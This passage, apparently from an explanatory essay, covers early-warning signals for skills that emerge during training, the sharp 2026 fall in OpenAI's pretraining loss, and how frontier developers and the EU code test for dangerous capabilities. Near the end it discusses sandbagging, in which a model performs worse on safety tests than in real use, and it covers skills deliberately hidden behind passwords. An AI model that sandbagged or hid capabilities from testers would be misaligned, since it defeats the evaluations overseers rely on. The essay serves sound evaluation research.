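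For a skill that will appear on day 50 of training, the alarm would sound about 8 days earlier, on day 42. Developers would not know the exact date at that point. The general rule would give them a window from day 47 to day 57, so the skill might be anywhere from 5 to 15 days away.

The general rule is less precise than the fixed one. In the original experiment, an alarm at step 5,500 would give a window 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 under the fixed rule. The 1,375-step window is not much narrower than the full range of arrival times. Developers who want the tighter window have to train a group of networks with the same settings first, which is cheap for a two-layer network but too expensive for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

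### A language built to fool the alarm

Billa's proposed precursor had also occurred in a network that never learned the skill. To test for such false alarms, Howe trained fifteen networks that could not acquire induction. Ten learned from text without repetition, where copying does not help, and five had only one layer, so they lacked the earlier head that induction requires. The alarm did not go off in any of them.

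Howe had expected false alarms in the ten runs without repetition, but none occurred, because the next token in that language depends only on the current one, so attending to the previous token did not help. Howe therefore built a second language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. With this language, false alarms occurred in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction.

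A new alarm fixed this by requiring both previous-token attention and an early, partial improvement in copying at the same test. It gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 unblocked runs, it ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Both signals were needed, since the early improvement in copying alone gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs, and in the first language its timing was almost unrelated to when the skill arrived. Across all the experiments, the alarm suited to each one gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

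Howe's experiments on grokking show that a warning can also fail when training changes. One forecasting method combined several signals, including the overall size of the network's weights, and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the network generalized. Its warning collapsed on runs where Howe had interfered with the growth of the weights, which disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down. A simpler measure still gave warning on those runs, but was more prone to false alarms elsewhere.

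The language-model forecasts cover one skill, in two-layer networks. They depended most on knowing the role of previous-token heads, which Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022, before the experiment began. For programming, persuasion or planning, nobody knows which internal change precedes the skill, and Howe's method can test a proposed precursor but cannot find one.

Public checkpoints of larger models show the same order of events but don't test the forecast. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when the model showed no sign of copying. By the next checkpoint Howe lists, at 21 billion tokens, the model had the skill. With only one run for each set of settings and such wide gaps between checkpoints, we can't measure how much warning the head would have given. One of the Pythia models lost much of its induction ability late in training, so a forecast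 of when a skill will appear doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) argued that developers should track perplexity, a measure equivalent to the loss, and published OpenAI's results for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same held-out text from the company's code, after pretraining but before any later training. The results gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare loss with skills in leading models.

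For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

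The cause is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, and extending it would be a mistake. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

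Pachocki's post relates loss to skills in general terms. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7. Moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the pace since February, but more than three years at the earlier pace.

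The figure of 0.76 is weak evidence of a loss threshold for research mathematics, because it comes from a single developer's models and OpenAI identified it after the results had arrived. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The test text stayed the same throughout, but equal loss is a good guide to equal skill only if the training data also stay the same, which is unlikely over four years of development.

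Models also became much more skilled with hardly any change in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from training done after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point from Anthropic's experience. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

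Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much open-weight models improve in ways that pretraining loss doesn't show. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open models. The uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75% of that rate, and the leading closed models may differ.

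Conversely, Techkoll reports that the Epoch index and a similar one from METR show no break in early 2026 to match the sudden fall in loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long answers to reason step by step, and that progress in this ability drives benchmark scores even when the loss barely moves.

A faster fall in loss is therefore a reason to expect stronger models soon, but it does not show what they will be able to do. Pachocki's own forecast also does not name the skills that should appear, so when a model reaches a loss of 0.69, it will be hard to judge whether the forecast succeeded.

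## What this means for testing models during development

AI developers test models for dangerous skills, such as helping to make biological weapons or break into computer systems, and use the results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies, most of which define levels of capability that would pose severe risks. A low score on one of these tests is reassuring only if the test would have detected the skill in a model that had it.

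### What a flat score supports

A flat score shows only that the model did not produce enough answers that the marking scheme accepts, given these prompts, this software and this many attempts. The extra evidence developers need before concluding more depends on how the skill might be hidden.

To rule out rare successes, testers need more samples or finer scores, because even 200 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of 1%. Suppose testers want to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the testers need about 28,000 failures in a row. Few developers could run that many attempts at a task that takes an agent hours, so they also need scores that measure progress before the first success.

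Testing each step of a task separately can show how much of a skill a model has. The biological tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover five stages of creating a threat, from the idea to the release. A model that could help with four of them might score zero on a test of the whole process. Models often fail to combine steps that they can do separately, so passing all five tests wouldn't prove that a model could carry out the process alone. But a person using the model could combine the steps, or get help with a missing one elsewhere, so a model that can help with most of the steps may already be dangerous if misused.

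When ordinary prompts might miss an ability, testers have to try harder to draw it out, and one improved method may not be enough. Qin and colleagues gave six base models the same 500 software bugs using two agent programs, SWE-agent and OpenHands. A 9-billion-parameter model fixed 22% of the bugs per attempt with SWE-agent and 33% with OpenHands, while a 30-billion-parameter model fixed 7% with SWE-agent and 4% with OpenHands. A developer that used only one of these programs would have underrated one of the models.

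Testers can check an elicitation method on a model in which they have deliberately hidden a skill, as Greenblatt and Roger did with passwords. If the method can't recover that skill, its failure to find a skill in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the skill is absent. Recovering the hidden skill is only partly reassuring, because a skill that training left only partly connected to the model's output may be harder to draw out than one hidden on purpose.

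Measuring a model's internals could give warning before its answers improve, but nobody yet knows what to measure for dangerous skills such as planning a cyberattack.

### What the companies and the EU require

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties took effect in August 2025 and the Commission began enforcing them a year later.

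The company policies are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI added a second document for legal purposes, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the older one the foundation of its approach. The main provisions on testing are:

| | Tests during development | Elicitation | Margin |
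|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Lighter tests at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies; a full assessment before release | At least state of the art in full evaluations | An "appropriate" allowance for later improvements and weak elicitation |
| Google DeepMind | Checks on various checkpoints after post-training runs; a full assessment before the first outside release | "Appropriate" agent software, computing time and other aids | Alert thresholds below the critical level |
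| OpenAI | A checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest severe risk before release; automated tests before release | Highest settings, best available agent software, and a version that rarely refuses | Treats each result as a lower bound on capability |
| Anthropic | No schedule for tests during training; risk reports every three to six months | No specific standard | No specific size |

Post-training is the instruction and reinforcement training that follows pretraining. Anthropic's row covers only its main policy. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating risks, including through capability tests, and addresses legal requirements in separate documents.

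None of the three companies commits in these policies to testing at fixed intervals during pretraining. Under the EU code, developers can define their trigger points by measures such as time, training computation or stage of development, but they choose the spacing. Their full evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties", which a fixed list of benchmarks could miss.

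The code sets a demanding standard for elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring methods that match both what likely misusers could do and how people will normally use the model, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time per answer. But this standard is in an appendix that the lighter tests don't have to follow. Developers can therefore comply with fairly weak elicitation during pretraining, when ordinary prompts are especially likely to miss a skill. They must test more thoroughly if the lighter tests give cause for concern, but a skill that those tests miss won't trigger the further testing.

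Google DeepMind's screening has a similar weakness, because after the first release the company decides whether a new version needs another full assessment partly from general benchmarks. In the pretraining run that Qin and colleagues followed, the average of the usual benchmarks barely moved while the model became noticeably better at fixing software. Google DeepMind may also run lighter versions of its tests for specific threats, which would make it less likely to miss such a change.

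OpenAI's rule for testing checkpoints depends on forecasts, which are least reliable for skills that no model has shown yet. The rule therefore doesn't call for tests of skills that the forecasts missed. The EU code makes forecasts easier to check. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached, and explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which the EU's AI Office can later compare with what happened.

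### How large the margin should be

Anthropic's earlier policies scheduled full assessments by increases in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods, and aimed for a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. A model just outside that buffer has one sixth of the effective compute it would need to become dangerous. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase, the model has four sixths by the next test, so the developer catches it inside the buffer but before the threshold. With a threefold buffer, the model could go from one third to four thirds between tests, crossing the threshold unnoticed.

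In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. It said that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. It also extended the maximum time between assessments from three months of post-training improvements to six, because the shorter schedule had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

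Anthropic's reason for testing less often is good if the alternative is frequent testing with a weak test. If a set of prompts can't draw out a skill, running them twice as often won't reveal it. Frequent tests help most when they are sensitive and the skill could develop quickly.

A buffer measured in compute also accounts only for the progress a model makes toward the threshold through more training. Better elicitation can raise a score sharply without any training, as the log format used by Qin and colleagues did. A sixfold buffer might not cover a jump like that, and nobody knows how to convert better elicitation into an equivalent amount of compute for every skill. Developers therefore need one allowance for further training and another for abilities their tests may have missed. The EU code requires them to consider both but lets them decide how large each allowance should be.

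Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds so that an alert goes off before a model could reach a critical level between full assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or change the thresholds. It may also move a threshold to keep the buffer appropriate when a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level. Moving it is reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious, but risky if the model only seems far from that level because of poor elicitation, since the same mistake would then delay the next alert.

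### False alarms and overstated skills

Suppose a developer monitors 100 skills, and each skill's alarm has a 5% chance of going off at a check when that skill isn't coming. If none of the skills are coming, each check will still produce five alarms on average, and if the alarms are independent, 99.4% of checks will produce at least one. If two skills are coming and the monitor catches both, about five of the roughly seven alarms will be false, so people who investigate alarms will soon learn to expect nothing from them.

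To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% per check, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% for each skill. Showing that an alarm is that reliable would take about 6,000 training runs in which the skill can't develop and the alarm doesn't go off. Howe's unusually careful experiments on copying had 33 such runs.

Another remedy, which takes fewer resources, is to run follow-up tests. OpenAI starts with automated tests that have thresholds set in advance, and can follow them with what it calls deep dives, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. Five false alarms are tolerable if each takes an afternoon to dismiss, but not if each requires a laboratory study. Follow-up tests can remove false alarms, but they don't help with a skill that the automated tests missed unless someone asks for a deep dive anyway.

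Alarms based on internal measures have further problems. In one part of the grokking research, Howe tested alarms on networks that had built the structure needed for a skill but still could not generalize. No alarm gave useful warning while keeping the false-alarm rate to 5%. These networks showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before they generalized. Thresholds tuned on arithmetic failed on image classification, and vice versa. A developer with 100 skills to watch may therefore have to build and check many separate alarms, and repeat some of that work whenever the training method changes.

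Stronger elicitation can also exaggerate the performance most users will get. The 30-billion-parameter model that fixed 7% of bugs per attempt with SWE-agent fixed 24% at least once in eight attempts, but none in every attempt. The strongest model by the same measure fixed 59% at least once and 16% every time.

A model's success rate in one attempt and its success rate over several are both useful, provided that developers make clear that they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute found that company reports on dangerous skills included results from models given five attempts at each task. Such results give a sensible estimate of a persistent attacker's chance of success, but a poor estimate for an employee who uses the model once.

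Exaggerating a model's abilities can also lead to stricter safeguards than it needs. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even though it had no direct evidence that they had. It notes that a low score on some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not establish that the model is above it. Using such tests is cautious, but it restricts some models that could not have done the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent.

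### How much risk a hidden skill poses

Some people will see hidden skills as a reason for wide safety margins and continual testing. Google DeepMind warns that other groups may put much more effort into drawing out a skill than a developer puts into testing for it. OpenAI expects elicitation methods to keep improving, so it treats the results of one round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities. If a model's weights are public, people can keep trying new methods for years, and the developer cannot take the model back.

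However, a skill that nobody can easily draw out poses little immediate risk. A model in the middle of training usually has few users, and testing each checkpoint as though it were about to be released would take time from better tests. Most early signs in small networks also don't show how dangerous a skill is, or whether the finished model will have it.

The disagreement narrows when we consider what access is needed to bring the skill out. Any user could have tried Park and colleagues' overprompts, but someone with only a chat window cannot perform a latent intervention. OpenAI similarly adjusts its tests to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning a model if it plans to release the weights. This works only while access stays as planned. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them too, so the case for a narrow margin depends on good security.

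It also matters who is already trying to use the skill. Google DeepMind does not expect outsiders to work harder than its own staff at getting models to do AI research, so it can use its own progress as evidence of what the models can do. Most dangerous skills get no such effort, because a company has a commercial reason to find out whether its model can write better training code but not whether it can help with a weapon. Extra elicitation is therefore most valuable for skills that ordinary product development does not test.

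The argument that a hidden skill is harmless also fails if the model can use the skill without a person drawing it out. A model that sandbags, meaning that it performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use, might use a skill in its work that testers had failed to find. OpenAI also studies sandbagging, and its policy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. For an ordinary hidden skill, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can test again when a better elicitation method appears and restrict access if necessary. A developer that publishes the weights has to allow for future methods before release.
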